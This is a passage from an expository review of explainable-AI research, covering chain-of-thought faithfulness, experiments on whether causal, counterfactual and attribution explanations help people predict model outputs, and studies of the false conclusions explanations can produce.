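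The title of Zaman and Srivastava's paper is a reply to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), which had circulated in draft since 2025. The two groups disagree little in practice. Barez and colleagues want researchers to verify chains of thought before treating them as explanations, but to keep using them for communication and for monitoring models. Zaman and Srivastava claim only that a missing hint does not prove a chain of thought unfaithful, not that all chains of thought are faithful.

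### Using the explanation to predict other answers

Another way to test an explanation is to see whether a reader can use it to predict what the model will do next. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, give the example of a model that answers "yes" to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly. A reader would expect it to answer "yes" to "Can penguins fly?" If it answers "no", the explanation has misled the reader.

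Researchers found real cases where a language model's reason for one answer conflicted with its answer to a related question. When asked whether it is hard to get a bacon, lettuce and tomato sandwich in Casablanca, GPT-4 said yes, because Morocco is a mostly Muslim country where people seldom eat pork. When asked whether it is hard to find pork belly there, it said no.

In the full experiment, language models wrote new questions related to each explanation, and people worked out what answer the explanation implied for each question. If it implied no answer, the researchers dropped the question. On yes-or-no questions about general knowledge, GPT-4's answers matched the ones people had worked out 81 per cent of the time for chains of thought and 84 per cent for post-hoc explanations. How plausible people found an explanation was almost uncorrelated with how well it predicted the model's answers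 (a correlation of about 0.02).

These percentages don't show how much the explanations helped, because readers might have predicted many of the answers without them. Mayne and colleagues therefore had five language models predict each answer twice, with and without the explanation. They measured the gain as

gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For example, if the explanation raises accuracy from 70 to 80 per cent, it removes a third of the errors, so the gain is 33 per cent.

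One study tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of original and changed questions about topics such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. Most of the changed questions came from real records that differed from the original in at most two features, so they needed no rewriting. Explanations helped for every model, with gains of 11 to 37 per cent.

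This is good evidence that stated reasons carry useful information, but less of that information is specific to the model than the result suggests. Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The gain fell only slightly, from 35.9 to 31.7 per cent for the GPT-5 family and from 35.0 to 33.2 per cent for Gemma 3. They take the difference as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. But explanations from other models provided about nine tenths of the benefit, perhaps because different models weigh a patient's symptoms in much the same way.

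Some explanations failed badly, which the averages don't show. For between 6 and 9 per cent of the explanations from the larger models, all five predictors were wrong. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, on the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve, so the men died both times. Someone relying on its stated principle would have predicted that it would continue. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same. The gain was lowest on moral dilemmas, at 6 per cent, and highest on diabetes, at 43 per cent.

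All the predictors in that study were language models, and explanations may help people less. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to changed questions. Explanations raised their accuracy from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent, or 14 more correct predictions out of 700. Their average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. When language models made the predictions, explanations improved accuracy by about 15 percentage points for a stronger model and 30 for a weaker one. On the questions that people also answered, the language model's predictions matched theirs only about 60 per cent of the time, so it was a poor substitute for them.

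The result also depended on how the researchers changed the questions. Explanations raised people's accuracy by 6 points when the new question added background facts, but lowered it by 2 when GPT-3.5 had written the question. Some participants answered wrongly because they relied on a persuasive detail that did not affect the model's next answer.

### Two tests that can disagree

An explanation can help a reader predict a model's answers well and still omit a cause of them. Suppose a reader uses the loan model's explanations to predict its decisions on 100 other applications. The income or the purpose is different in 90 of them, and only the town is different in the other 10. She predicts 80 of the 90 correctly but 3 of the 10, because no explanation mentions the town. Her accuracy is 83 per cent. If she would have scored 70 per cent without the explanations, she has gained 13 of a possible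 30 percentage points. That is a gain of 43 per cent, higher than the average for any of the 18 real models.

An explanation can also include every cause of a decision without showing how each one affected it. A loan applicant who reads "I considered your income, the purpose of the loan and your town" cannot tell whether a different income or town would have changed the decision.

| | Checking for omitted causes | Predicting other answers |
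|---|---|---|
| What changes | Usually one concept or hint | Often several features |
| What counts as success | The explanation cites whatever changed the answer | A reader predicts the new answer more accurately |
| What it can miss | An explanation too vague to use | A cause that seldom varies in the test questions |
| A source of error | Edits that change more than intended | Readers who could have guessed without the explanation |

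Someone who suspects discrimination needs the first test, because the cause that matters to them may affect only a few decisions. The second test is more useful to a hospital that wants to know how a model will treat its next hundred patients, provided the test patients resemble the real ones.

In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) tried to improve both results through training. They rewarded a model for chains of thought that let a second model predict its answers to changed questions. Depending on the version of the training, the changed question was either the original without its hint or a related question on the same topic. When a chain of thought failed to reveal a hint's influence, the model rewrote it to state that influence, and the researchers trained the model on the new version.

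Training with hints made the second model much better at telling whether a hint had changed an answer. Its score, which penalises both missed influences and false alarms, rose by 35 points. Training on related questions raised the accuracy of its predictions by only 2 points. The two gains are not directly comparable, because the scales differ and Hase and Potts deliberately chose related questions with surprising answers. Still, a model can evidently learn to report the influence of hints without its reasoning becoming much more informative about its other answers. The improvement also did not carry over to hints against an answer rather than for one. The training does not discourage a model from following hints, so it may defer to the professor as often as before.

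## Experiments on which explanations help people predict a model

Hong and Roth's participants predicted GPT-4's answers hardly any better with its explanations than without them. That experiment tested only explanations that GPT-4 gave. With a simpler model, researchers can write the explanations themselves and compare different kinds. As in that experiment, they usually measure how accurately people can predict the model's outputs, which is called *simulatability*. They also ask people how satisfying or helpful they find an explanation, but these ratings often don't match how accurately people predict the outputs.

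### What people look for in an explanation

In 2019 the computer scientist Tim Miller reviewed what philosophers and psychologists had learned about everyday explanation, and researchers in explainable AI often cite his review. People's explanations are contrastive. Someone who asks why a lender refused a loan usually wants to know why the lender refused it rather than approving it. People also name only a few of the many possible causes, and tend to pick unusual ones. A fire needs both a spark and oxygen, but people name the spark as the cause because oxygen is always there.

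The psychologist Tania Lombrozo published experiments in 2007 that showed a preference for explanations with few causes. People explaining two symptoms in an imaginary patient preferred one disease that caused both to two separate diseases, and they needed disproportionately strong evidence to favour the more complicated explanation. *User-centred Counterfactual Explanations for Explainable AI* (2024), a doctoral thesis from University College Dublin, reports two more experiments on simplicity, with 213 and 313 people. These experiments confirmed the general preference but showed that it depends on how probable the explanations are and on whether people are reasoning about causes or effects.

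Causal and counterfactual statements serve different purposes in everyday thinking. People explaining what caused a car crash tend to name the drunk driver, but when they imagine how the victim could have avoided it, they tend to think of a different route home. *Features of Explainability* (Warren, Keane and Byrne, 2022) cites research in which people who imagined a bad event came up with twice as many causal explanations as counterfactual thoughts. It also cites an eye-tracking study in which people who heard a causal statement looked at a single picture, while those who heard a counterfactual looked at several. This suggests that counterfactuals make people think about both what happened and what might have happened, so they convey more but take more effort.

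### The case for and against a complete list

An attribution that covers every feature conflicts with much of this. The loan model in Sarpong and Commey's checklist has 14 features, so its attribution gives an applicant 14 numbers, which compare her with the average applicant. She would probably prefer a comparison with someone the lender approved. Attributions do tend to favour unusual features. In the salary example, where 35 people in 100 had a degree, the credit for Tom's degree was 5.2. If 90 in 100 had one, it would have been only 0.8.

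The explanations that people like can mislead them about other cases. The lender in the earlier examples, which subtracts twice an applicant's debt from her income, could truthfully tell one applicant that it would have approved her on an income of £40,000. This explanation is short and contrastive, but a reader who relies on it may expect the lender to approve someone who earns £42,000 and owes £15,000. That applicant would score only 12, and the lender requires 20. The full rule would let the reader predict every decision. It fits into one sentence because the model just adds the effects of two features, and few people could keep track of a rule in which 14 features interact.

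People can at least read a list of credits if the chart is simple. *Evaluating the utility of feature importance visualizations in SHAP* (Collaris, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 546 people in total, using a model that predicted house prices from 12 features. The experiments compared an ordinary bar chart with two more elaborate designs. A *waterfall plot* lays the credits end to end, from the model's average output to its prediction. A *force plot* puts the positive credits on one side of the prediction and the negative credits on the other, like opposing forces.

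Bar charts and waterfall plots did equally well, and force plots seemed to do worse. Collaris and colleagues had expected the elaborate designs to do better, because these show that the credits add up to the prediction, which some of the questions tested. Participants' skills and experience did not change the result. The questions were about the house in the chart, so they tested whether people could read an attribution but not whether it would help them predict the price of another house.

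*Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (Dinu, Bigham and Kolter, 2020) tested whether attributions help people choose between models. The researchers showed 796 people explanations of pairs of models that predicted the price of Airbnb listings, and asked which model would be more accurate. They had trained one model on listings in New York and the other on listings in Los Angeles, and tested both in New York, so the New York model was the better choice. Some participants saw attributions from SHAP, others saw the weights of one of two kinds of linear model, and a control group saw random numbers as a "placebo explanation".

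| What people saw | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| SHAP attributions | 61.6% |
| Random numbers | 54.8% |
| Weights of a lasso model | 54.2% |
| Weights of a ridge model | 50.9% |

SHAP beat the placebo, which was random numbers, by about 7 percentage points, but both sets of real linear weights did slightly worse than the placebo. The placebo group may have beaten chance because the screen also showed each model's error on one listing, and some people probably chose the model with the smaller error. Without the placebo, a reader might have credited that effect to the explanations.

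The number of features on the screen ranged from 1 to 19 and had no detectable effect. Dinu and colleagues contrast this with earlier work by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, in which people predicted a model's outputs better when it had fewer features. Both results can be right, because picking the more accurate of two models is a different task from predicting a model's outputs.

### The drink-driving app

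Warren and colleagues directly tested how well causal and counterfactual explanations help people predict a model. They note that computer scientists had proposed more than 100 ways to generate counterfactual explanations but had seldom tested them on people. A review of 117 papers on the subject found that only 21 per cent included any test with users.

They recruited 127 people online to try an imaginary app called SafeLimit, which judges whether someone has drunk too much alcohol to drive legally. It uses five features: units of alcohol, body weight, the length of time spent drinking, gender, and whether the person's stomach was full or empty. The experiment had three stages:

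1. In the training phase, participants saw 40 people's details one at a time and judged whether each person was over the limit. After each answer they saw the app's decision and an explanation.
2. In the testing phase, they judged 40 new cases without seeing the app's decisions or any explanations.
3. They then rated their satisfaction with the explanations and their trust in the app. Each scale had eight statements with up to five points each, so totals could range from 8 to 40.

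The three groups differed only in what they read during training. One group read counterfactuals, for example that John would have been under the limit if he had drunk 3 units instead of 4. Another read causal statements, such as "John is over the limit because he drank 4 units". The control group read only that John was over the limit.

| Group | People | Correct predictions | Satisfaction | Trust |
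|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 41 | 63.6% | 27.8 | 26.2 |
| "Because" | 43 | 61.4% | 22.8 | 20.2 |
| No reason | 43 | 59.0% | 25.9 | 23.1 |

The accuracy figures combine the training and testing phases. Only the difference between the first and last groups was statistically reliable. It amounts to three or four more correct answers out of 80, when guessing would produce about 40. On the measure of gain that Mayne and colleagues used for language models, counterfactuals removed 11 per cent of the errors that people made without a reason. The difference is nearly 0.6 of the typical spread between participants, which researchers would call a medium-sized effect. (The paper gives 0.22, but this does not fit its own averages and spreads.)

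The "because" group's average fell between those of the counterfactual group and the group given no reason, and did not differ reliably from either. The published averages and spreads are consistent with counterfactuals doing anywhere from about 1 percentage point worse to about 6 points better than "because" statements. The comparison between "because" and no reason is just as uncertain, so these results do not show that causal statements work as well as counterfactuals, or that they have no effect.

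The ratings showed a different pattern. People rated causal statements lowest on both satisfaction and trust, reliably below counterfactuals but not reliably below no reason at all. They also rated counterfactuals higher than no reason, though not reliably.

The type of feature affected accuracy too. People did best when the app asked them to consider gender. Whichever explanation they read, they improved with practice on gender and on whether the stomach was full, but not on weight, units or drinking time. Warren and colleagues think the number of possible values matters, since gender and stomach fullness had only two each, while drinking time had 60 in these cases. They suggest that explanations should use two-valued features where possible. This is reasonable if the aim is to help people learn, but an explanation based on gender is little help to a drinker who wants to change the result.

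### What a one-line "because" can show

The counterfactual sentences gave people more information than the "because" sentences. People who read that John would have been under the limit on 3 units also learned the app's decision about a second, slightly different person. Over 40 training cases, the counterfactual group therefore saw 80 decisions, in pairs on opposite sides of the limit. "Because he drank 4 units" repeats a number already on the screen and adds only that this number mattered.

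The causal sentences could seem to contradict one another, because the researchers chose cases close to the limit, with half on each side. One person might be over the limit because he drank 4 units, and a heavier person under it because he drank 4 units. Each sentence makes sense if the reader supplies the right comparison, which is more than 3 units in the first case and fewer than 5 in the second. The sentences left that comparison out, which probably explains why people found them unsatisfying.

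Neither kind of sentence meets Woodward's standard for an explanation. The counterfactual gives the outcome at one alternative value, the "because" sentence gives no alternative outcome, and neither states the general rule that links drinking to the decision. The experiment compared only these two kinds of short sentence, so its results are only weak evidence about causal explanations in general, which could include a rule, a graph or a description of how the app combines weight with units.

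Warren and colleagues acknowledge this limit and note that earlier studies of causal rules had more favourable results. In one, people who could consult a set of if-then rules predicted a system's recommendations accurately and quickly, but did worse when they had to say whether a recommendation would change if one input changed. In another, contrastive rules helped people identify the feature that determined a blood-sugar app's advice, and made them feel they understood it better. But they predicted the app's advice no better than a control group, and tended to follow it even when it was wrong.

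A fairer comparison would give each group the same facts in different words. For example, one group could read that John was over the limit because he drank 4 units instead of 3, and the other that he would have been under the limit if he had drunk 3.

### Familiar and unfamiliar apps

Psychologists came closer to this comparison in four later experiments with 720 people in total. They used general terms in the explanations instead of exact numbers. One group read that Zoe would have been over the limit if she had drunk more, and another read that she was under it because she drank few units. Participants rated the helpfulness of 16 such explanations and then judged 16 new cases.

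To test how much people relied on what they already knew about alcohol, the researchers invented a second app, ChemSafe, which judges whether a chemical is safe to handle. They gave it the same cases with different labels, changing units of alcohol to pH and drinking time to exposure time. The cases again lay close to the limit.

In the first experiment, 177 people predicted the app's decisions. They rated counterfactuals as clearly more helpful than causal statements, but predicted equally accurately and were equally confident with both. This fits the idea that the drink-driving counterfactuals had helped by supplying an extra decision, since here the two kinds of explanation differed in wording but had nearly the same content. The accuracy result is only suggestive, because the first drink-driving study also found no reliable difference between the two kinds.

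In the other experiments, the researchers asked people for their own decisions, such as whether they would drive, or reversed all the app's decisions so that it was always wrong. Accuracy here means agreement with the app, even when the app was wrong.

| Task | Alcohol | Chemicals |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the app | 66% | 56% |
| Make one's own decision | 63% | 57% |
| Predict the reversed app | 42% | 52% |
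| Make one's own decision after using the reversed app | 43% | 53% |

The low scores for the reversed alcohol app show that people mostly relied on their own knowledge. They had just seen the app make 16 wrong decisions, but they still expected it to make sensible ones. A rough calculation separates the effect of prior knowledge from that of the examples and their explanations. Suppose that prior knowledge alone would produce a score of k per cent on the normal app and 100 − k on the reversed one, and that the examples add the same amount e to both. Then k + e = 66 and 100 − k + e = 42, which gives k = 62 and e = 4. The same calculation for the chemicals app gives k = 52 and e = 4, so the examples and their explanations would have added only about 4 points in either domain.

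A high score in a familiar domain is therefore weak evidence that an explanation works. Prior knowledge helped here because the alcohol app's formula roughly follows the real causes of intoxication. It would help less with the salary model, where people would have to learn that a penthouse changes the model's prediction even though it does not affect pay.

Counterfactuals did improve accuracy in the second experiment, when 173 people made their own decisions, but the effect depended on the right answer. People who had read counterfactuals were right about 15 percentage points more often when it was safe to drive or to handle the chemical, and about 8 points less often when it was unsafe. The researchers suggest that whichever sentence mentions the bad result makes more of an impression. A counterfactual mentions the bad result when the real result was good, and a "because" sentence mentions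 it when the real result was bad.

More worryingly, people who had read counterfactuals were more willing to go ahead in both situations, by about 15 points when it was safe and 8 when it was not. The counterfactuals mainly made people more willing to take the risk, and raised their accuracy by only 3 or 4 points overall. Ruth Byrne, a psychologist who worked on the drink-driving study, has since reported in *How people understand counterfactual explanations for decisions by AI systems* (2024) that people's preferences do not fully match the accuracy of their predictions, and that counterfactuals can influence choices between safe and risky options.

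When the app was always wrong, people found the two kinds of explanation equally helpful, and which kind they read made no reliable difference to their accuracy. None of the four experiments included a group without explanations, so the results show how one wording compares with another but not how much either helped.

### A causal graph for a StarCraft player

One-line statements are a minimal form of causal explanation. Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, tested a richer form on an agent that plays the strategy game StarCraft II. In this game, players construct buildings, train an army and try to destroy their opponent's. The method has four steps:

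1. A person draws a causal graph of the game, in which each arrow belongs to an action. For example, building a barracks leads to more soldiers, who destroy more enemy units.
2. While the agent trains, software estimates the strength of each effect from the agent's experience.
3. To answer a "why" question, the software follows the arrows from the agent's action to its goals. It reports the first and last links and leaves out any in between.
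4. To answer a "why not" question, it follows the arrows from the other action as well and reports only what differs.

Suppose someone asks why the agent built a supply depot instead of a barracks. The agent has one depot, and the software calculates that three would be best. The software's answer is that the agent needs more depots to destroy more enemy units and buildings. This answer is contrastive, and it is short because the method omits intermediate causes.

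The researchers divided 120 people evenly into four groups. Each person watched five 15-second clips of the agent, and people in three of the groups could also ask questions about its actions. Everyone then watched eight new clips and predicted what the agent would do next. A correct answer scored 2 points, "I don't know" scored 1 and a wrong answer scored 0, so someone who always answered "I don't know" would have scored 8.

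| Explanation | Average score out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Causal graph | 10.90 |
| Causal graph with more detailed actions | 10.20 |
| Variables that the action is likely to increase | 8.97 |
| None | 8.53 |

The causal graph group scored reliably higher than the last two groups. The version with more detail did not differ reliably from any other, so it is unclear whether the extra detail was harmful or just useless. People did only slightly worse on clips that required combining several explanations to predict unfamiliar behaviour, which suggests that they had learned more than a list of past actions.

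People rated the causal explanations as more complete and satisfying than the lists of variables, but they rated their own understanding of the agent only 0.4 points higher on a five-point scale. That difference was not statistically significant, and neither were any of the differences in trust. Madumal and colleagues suggest that trust may take longer to develop, or that the agent was not a trustworthy player.

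The result is the best evidence here that a causal explanation can improve people's predictions, but it does not show which part of the explanation helped. The successful group received a diagram, a statement of the agent's goals and a contrast with other actions, all at once. The graph also describes how actions affect the game, not how the agent's neural network chooses them, so it can explain the agent's behaviour only if the agent acts as the graph implies. The researchers checked this by using the graph to predict the agent's actions, and the predictions were right about 95 per cent of the time in StarCraft. Predictions from the graph for a simulated walking robot were right only 57 per cent of the time, so people who trusted that graph would have been misled about how the robot behaves.

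*Evaluation of an AI System Explanation Interface* (Tittle, Niehaus and colleagues, 2019), a smaller study, had the opposite result. It tested CAMEL (Causal Models to Explain Learning), a system that uses a causal model and a narrative to explain how a classifier detects pedestrians. In an experiment with 22 people, CAMEL increased their trust in the classifier and their acceptance of it, but not the accuracy of their predictions. With so few people, only a large improvement in accuracy was likely to show up, so the result does not contradict the StarCraft experiment. It does show that people may come to trust a system before there is any sign that they can predict it.

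### More recent experiments

The Dublin thesis repeated the comparison from the drink-driving study in two experiments, with 136 and 211 people. It concludes that counterfactuals improve understanding and are slightly better than causal explanations, and that people prefer them. A slight advantage is consistent with the original study's figures. Much of the other recent work measures what people like without testing what they can predict.

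Trapp, Sadeghi and Vogelsang (2025), in *From Facts to Foils*, compared causal and counterfactual explanations in imaginary smart buildings, where lights, doors and speakers follow automatic rules. Their software builds in several habits that psychologists have described. It rejects any counterfactual that needs more than three changes and favours undoing recent or unusual events. They showed 17 people six puzzling situations, such as a locked meeting room, and asked them to rank a causal explanation, a counterfactual one and no explanation.

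Participants had no clear favourite between causal and counterfactual explanations. They preferred causal explanations under time pressure and counterfactuals when they wanted to change something. On a five-point scale, they rated the language of the causal explanations much higher (4.24 against 2.94) but the content about the same (3.53 against 3.65). Some of the counterfactuals were clumsily worded, for example, that the door would be open "if it was not before 8:30 a.m.", so better writing might narrow the gap in language. The 17 participants were personal contacts of the researchers, and were too few to settle which kind most people prefer.

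*Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) examined the common assumption that the best counterfactual is the one closest to the original case. In a pilot study with 20 people, the explanations that people preferred matched the closest ones only 64 per cent of the time. In a second study, 41 people considered realistic credit applications over two days, and the resulting model of personal preferences predicted their choices 84 per cent of the time. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026), people rated 85 counterfactuals for qualities such as plausibility and ease of understanding. These studies can help designers produce explanations that people will accept, but they cannot show whether someone who accepts an explanation could predict the model's next decision.

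*Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) describes earlier experiments with conflicting results. In one, counterfactual explanations increased satisfaction and trust but did not significantly improve people's predictions of the model. In another, by Wang and Yin, they improved predictions but did not reliably make people more confident.

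### Why feeling and performance come apart

Prediction and ratings have disagreed in both directions:

| Comparison | People | Prediction | Ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warren and colleagues: counterfactual and no reason | 84 | 4.6 percentage points better | No reliable difference in satisfaction or trust |
| Warren and colleagues: counterfactual and "because" | 84 | No reliable difference | Higher satisfaction and trust |
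| First of the four later experiments: counterfactual and "because" | 177 | No reliable difference | Counterfactuals more helpful |
| Madumal and colleagues: causal graph and no explanation | 60 | 2.4 points better out of 16 | No reliable difference in felt understanding or trust |
| Tittle and colleagues: CAMEL | 22 | No improvement | Higher trust and acceptance |
| Hong and Roth: GPT-4's explanations and none | 28 | 2 percentage points better | Higher confidence |

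Some of this disagreement probably arises because small experiments miss small effects. In the drink-driving study, the gap between counterfactual and causal explanations was about 0.8 standard deviations for satisfaction, but less than 0.3 for accuracy. An experiment with about 40 people in each group will usually detect the satisfaction gap but miss the accuracy gap. A good chance of detecting the accuracy gap would require more than 200 people in each group. When an experiment finds that an explanation improved satisfaction but not prediction, prediction may therefore have improved too, by a smaller amount.

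People who rate an explanation usually consider whether it makes sense of the case they were shown, but to predict a new case, they need to know how the model treats other combinations of features. The lender's advice about a £40,000 income answers one applicant's question well but doesn't show how the model treats debt. Some qualities that people like in an explanation, such as a single cause and a single contrast, remove information they would need to predict other cases.

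People also overestimate how well they understand the causes behind familiar things. Warren and colleagues relate their results to this *illusion of explanatory depth*, which the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described in 2002. A fluent explanation may strengthen the illusion. In the drink-driving study, participants rated the app straight after making 40 predictions without feedback, so they had no recent evidence of their mistakes. Researchers could test whether this affected the ratings by telling people their scores first.

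Understanding a model better should sometimes reduce people's trust in it. Someone who learns that the skin cancer network responds to violet ink will predict its false alarms better and trust it less, so a drop in trust in an experiment with that network would be a sign that the explanation had worked.

AIhub's *Counterfactual explanations in explainable AI* (2023), an interview with Ulrike Kuhl, describes an experiment in which *upward* counterfactuals, which show how a result could have been better, increased both satisfaction and performance. The explanations may have motivated participants by matching what they were trying to do. Performance meant success at the task itself, so the experiment doesn't show that participants became better at predicting the model.

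## Studies of the wrong conclusions people draw

An explanation that barely helps people predict a model's outputs can still lead them to false conclusions. They may be wrong about the model, such as believing that a lender's formula depends most on income when it depends most on debt. They may also be wrong about the world, such as believing that living in a penthouse raises a person's pay because a model uses it to predict salary. These errors need different remedies, because someone who understands the salary model perfectly can still give a friend bad advice about earning more.

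### Advice to a friend

Tešić and Hahn designed their imaginary salary predictor to test for mistaken beliefs about the world. In the first of two experiments, they asked 93 people to imagine that a good friend wanted to earn more. The participants considered nine features of the friend's life, one at a time. Education and employment sector plausibly affect pay, while an office plant or a smart watch probably doesn't. Expensive clothes, expensive haircuts and a penthouse are more likely to result from a high salary than to cause it.

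The researchers assigned the participants at random to three groups:

- The control group (30 people) heard nothing about AI.
- The prediction group (31) learned that an AI system used these features and had predicted that the friend earned less than £30,000.
- The explanation group (32) learned the same and also read a counterfactual explanation for each feature. One said that the system would have predicted at least £30,000 if the friend had rented a penthouse.

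Everyone then answered three questions about each feature, on scales from 0 to 100: whether they would expect people with the feature to earn more, how confident they were in that answer, and whether they would recommend that the friend acquire the feature to raise his salary. Only the last question is about cause and effect, since someone could reasonably expect penthouse renters to earn more and still advise the friend against renting a penthouse to raise his salary.

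The explanation group was reliably more willing to recommend acting on the features than either of the other groups, which did not differ reliably from each other. On the first question, both groups that heard about the AI system thought the features were better predictors of salary than the control group did, but reading the explanations did not reliably strengthen that belief further.

A correlation is some evidence of causation, so the explanations could have changed people's beliefs about causes just by convincing them that penthouses and high salaries go together. In that case, the answers to the first question should have risen too. Tešić and Hahn conclude that the explanations changed people's beliefs about causes directly. With about 30 people in each group, though, the experiment could have missed a small increase in the answers to the first question.

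The explanations mainly changed advice about features that are unlikely to raise pay. The groups' recommendations differed reliably for the seven features other than education and sector, taken together. They did not differ reliably for education and sector, perhaps because people recommended these strongly whether or not they had read an explanation.

The effect was small, with the group people were in accounting for about 3 per cent of the variation in ratings. If the control and prediction groups had the same average rating, the explanation group's average would be a little less than 0.4 standard deviations higher. People generally gave low ratings to the idea of renting a penthouse to earn more, so the explanations made this bad advice somewhat more attractive but did not persuade most people to give it.

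Tešić and Hahn expected counterfactuals to have this effect because people often use them to think about causes. They describe a case from earlier research in which a runner with a sprained ankle takes a painkiller that causes fatigue, and loses a race. People blame the painkiller more for the loss if they know of another that would not have made her tired.

But the experiment does not show that the counterfactual wording was responsible. The explanation group also learned that each feature could reverse the prediction by itself, while the researchers told the prediction group that it did not know how much each feature mattered. A large attribution score for the penthouse might have changed people's advice just as much. A group that read attributions instead of counterfactuals would have tested this.

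### A note about correlation

The second experiment repeated the first with 271 people and tested a note as a remedy. Half of each group read the note twice, first on a separate page and again before the questions. The explanation group's version said that AI systems learn correlations, that the features they use may not cause higher salaries, and that the explanations describe these correlations, not the causes of higher salaries.

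Without the note, the explanation group was again the most willing to recommend acting on the features. This time the prediction group was also reliably more willing than the control group, so hearing that an AI system uses a feature may be enough to affect people's advice. With the note, the explanation group was less willing than without it, and did not differ reliably from the prediction group. The note made no reliable difference to the other groups or to the other two questions.

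The note therefore seems to have cancelled the effect of the explanations, but perhaps not the effect of merely hearing about the AI system.

The note was also indiscriminate, as ratings in the explanation group were lower with it for almost all nine features. It is useful for people to be less willing to recommend a penthouse, but not a degree if degrees really do raise pay. The note could not specify which features were causes, because that depends on causal assumptions that nobody can get from the model alone. Designers who know something about salaries could write a more specific warning, for example that people usually rent penthouses because they already earn a lot.

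The participants read the note just before they answered, so the experiment doesn't show whether the effect lasts or whether people would notice such a note in everyday use. Both experiments were about salaries, and all the participants were native English speakers in the UK or Ireland. Tešić and Hahn expect at least as much effect in less familiar domains, because the explanations consistently changed advice about features that people thought were only weakly related to pay. This is plausible but untested. They also suggest that explanations changing several features at once might affect causal beliefs less, since people find simple explanations more convincing.

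### Inferring what an explanation leaves out

The salary explanations were correct about the imaginary model, and people made mistakes only when they applied the explanations to the real world. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024) studied how people misunderstand the model itself. They showed 200 people in the UK explanations of models that estimate a patient's risk of a chronic disease from measurements such as glucose and body mass index. The models were simple enough for the researchers to check every explanation, so faulty explanations could not have caused the mistakes.

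Each participant saw four kinds of explanation, each for a different disease and patient:

- a bar chart of how much the model relies on each feature overall
- a map of how one patient's prediction changes with two of the features
- a counterfactual explanation
- the model itself, as a formula or a decision tree.

For each explanation, participants judged two claims as true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation gave enough information to judge only one of them. For example, the bar chart shows how important insulin is, but not whether more insulin raises or lowers the predicted risk. The map covers only two features, so it cannot show whether they matter most.

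People judged the first kind of claim correctly 85 per cent of the time for the map, 68 per cent for the bar chart, 53 per cent for the counterfactual and 50 per cent for the model itself. They were much worse at recognising what an explanation left out. They did best with counterfactuals, at 39 per cent, and reliably worse with the other three. "Cannot infer" was the right answer to four of the eight claims, but people chose it fewer than twice on average.

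Participants' confidence was a poor indicator of these mistakes. When an explanation could settle a claim, people who were right were more confident than people who were wrong, but when it could not, people who recognised this were less confident than those who gave a definite answer. This second difference was reliable for the bar chart and the model itself. Unsure people might have chosen "cannot infer" as a safe option, but that is unlikely to be the whole reason, because the least confident quarter of participants chose it only slightly more often than average.

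Xuan and colleagues conclude that explanations that are easier to understand are also more misleading. Their results support this only in part. The map and the bar chart were the easiest to understand, and people often read too much into them. But people understood the model itself least well, and they were not reliably better at recognising its limits than those of the map or the bar chart. Only the counterfactual was both harder to understand and less misleading. The claims also differed between explanations, so some may simply have been harder.

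Prior knowledge may have caused some of the errors. Someone who knows that a high body mass index is associated with diabetes might assume that the model treats it that way, without misreading the bar chart. That person would be inferring something about the model from a fact about the world, the reverse of what Tešić and Hahn observed. This is still a mistake, because a model can respond to a feature in the opposite way to what medicine suggests, as the glucose model did when it lowered its estimate for patients who had eaten more.

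More educated participants did slightly better on both kinds of claim. A background in science or technology helped people understand what the explanations showed, but made no reliable difference to whether they noticed what was missing.

### Confidence before and after a test

As suggested earlier, people might rate their understanding of the drink-driving app lower if they first saw how well they had predicted its outputs. Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) ran a test of this kind in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, using a random forest of 100 decision trees that predicted from seven features whether borrowers would miss loan payments.

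Participants saw a table of 16 loan requests. Red cells marked feature values that raised the predicted risk and blue cells those that lowered it, with stronger colours for larger Shapley values. They could load more requests or make up a borrower and see the prediction. Forty people took part by video call with a researcher, and 107 took part online without one. At several points they rated how well they understood the model, from 1 to 7:

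| Time of rating | With a researcher | Online |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions without explanations | Not asked | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing down how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After answering eight test questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

In the test, people predicted the model's output for new borrowers. Out of eight questions, those with a researcher got an average of 2.85 right and those online got 2.66, compared with 1.86 expected from guessing. Answering the questions did not reliably lower either group's ratings, but seeing the results did. After seeing their results, 63 per cent of the people with a researcher and 72 per cent of those online gave a lower rating than they had after exploring the explanations.

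Participants thought less of their understanding after the writing task, even though nobody had told them that they were wrong. This fall is more revealing than the one after they saw a poor score. Trying to explain the model was enough to expose gaps in their understanding, which is how psychologists first demonstrated the illusion of explanatory depth. The fall after writing was reliable only for the people with a researcher, who spent about 11 minutes writing, compared with about 7 online. Chromik and colleagues infer that writing an explanation corrects overconfidence only if people put enough effort into it.

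The explanations may not have caused most of the overconfidence. The online group rated its understanding at 4.33 before it saw any explanations, and they raised this by only 0.42. Its final rating was lower than its first. The researchers would have needed a group that took the test without explanations to find out how much the explanations contributed.

Chromik and colleagues also asked six people to think aloud. Most used unusual cases as starting points, and some built general rules from them. One concluded that self-employed people in rural areas were high risk, but missed that another feature, such as gender, also affected the prediction. Some assumed that a feature must always push the prediction in the same direction, and called the model illogical when they found a case where it did not.

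### When an explanation contradicts what people believe

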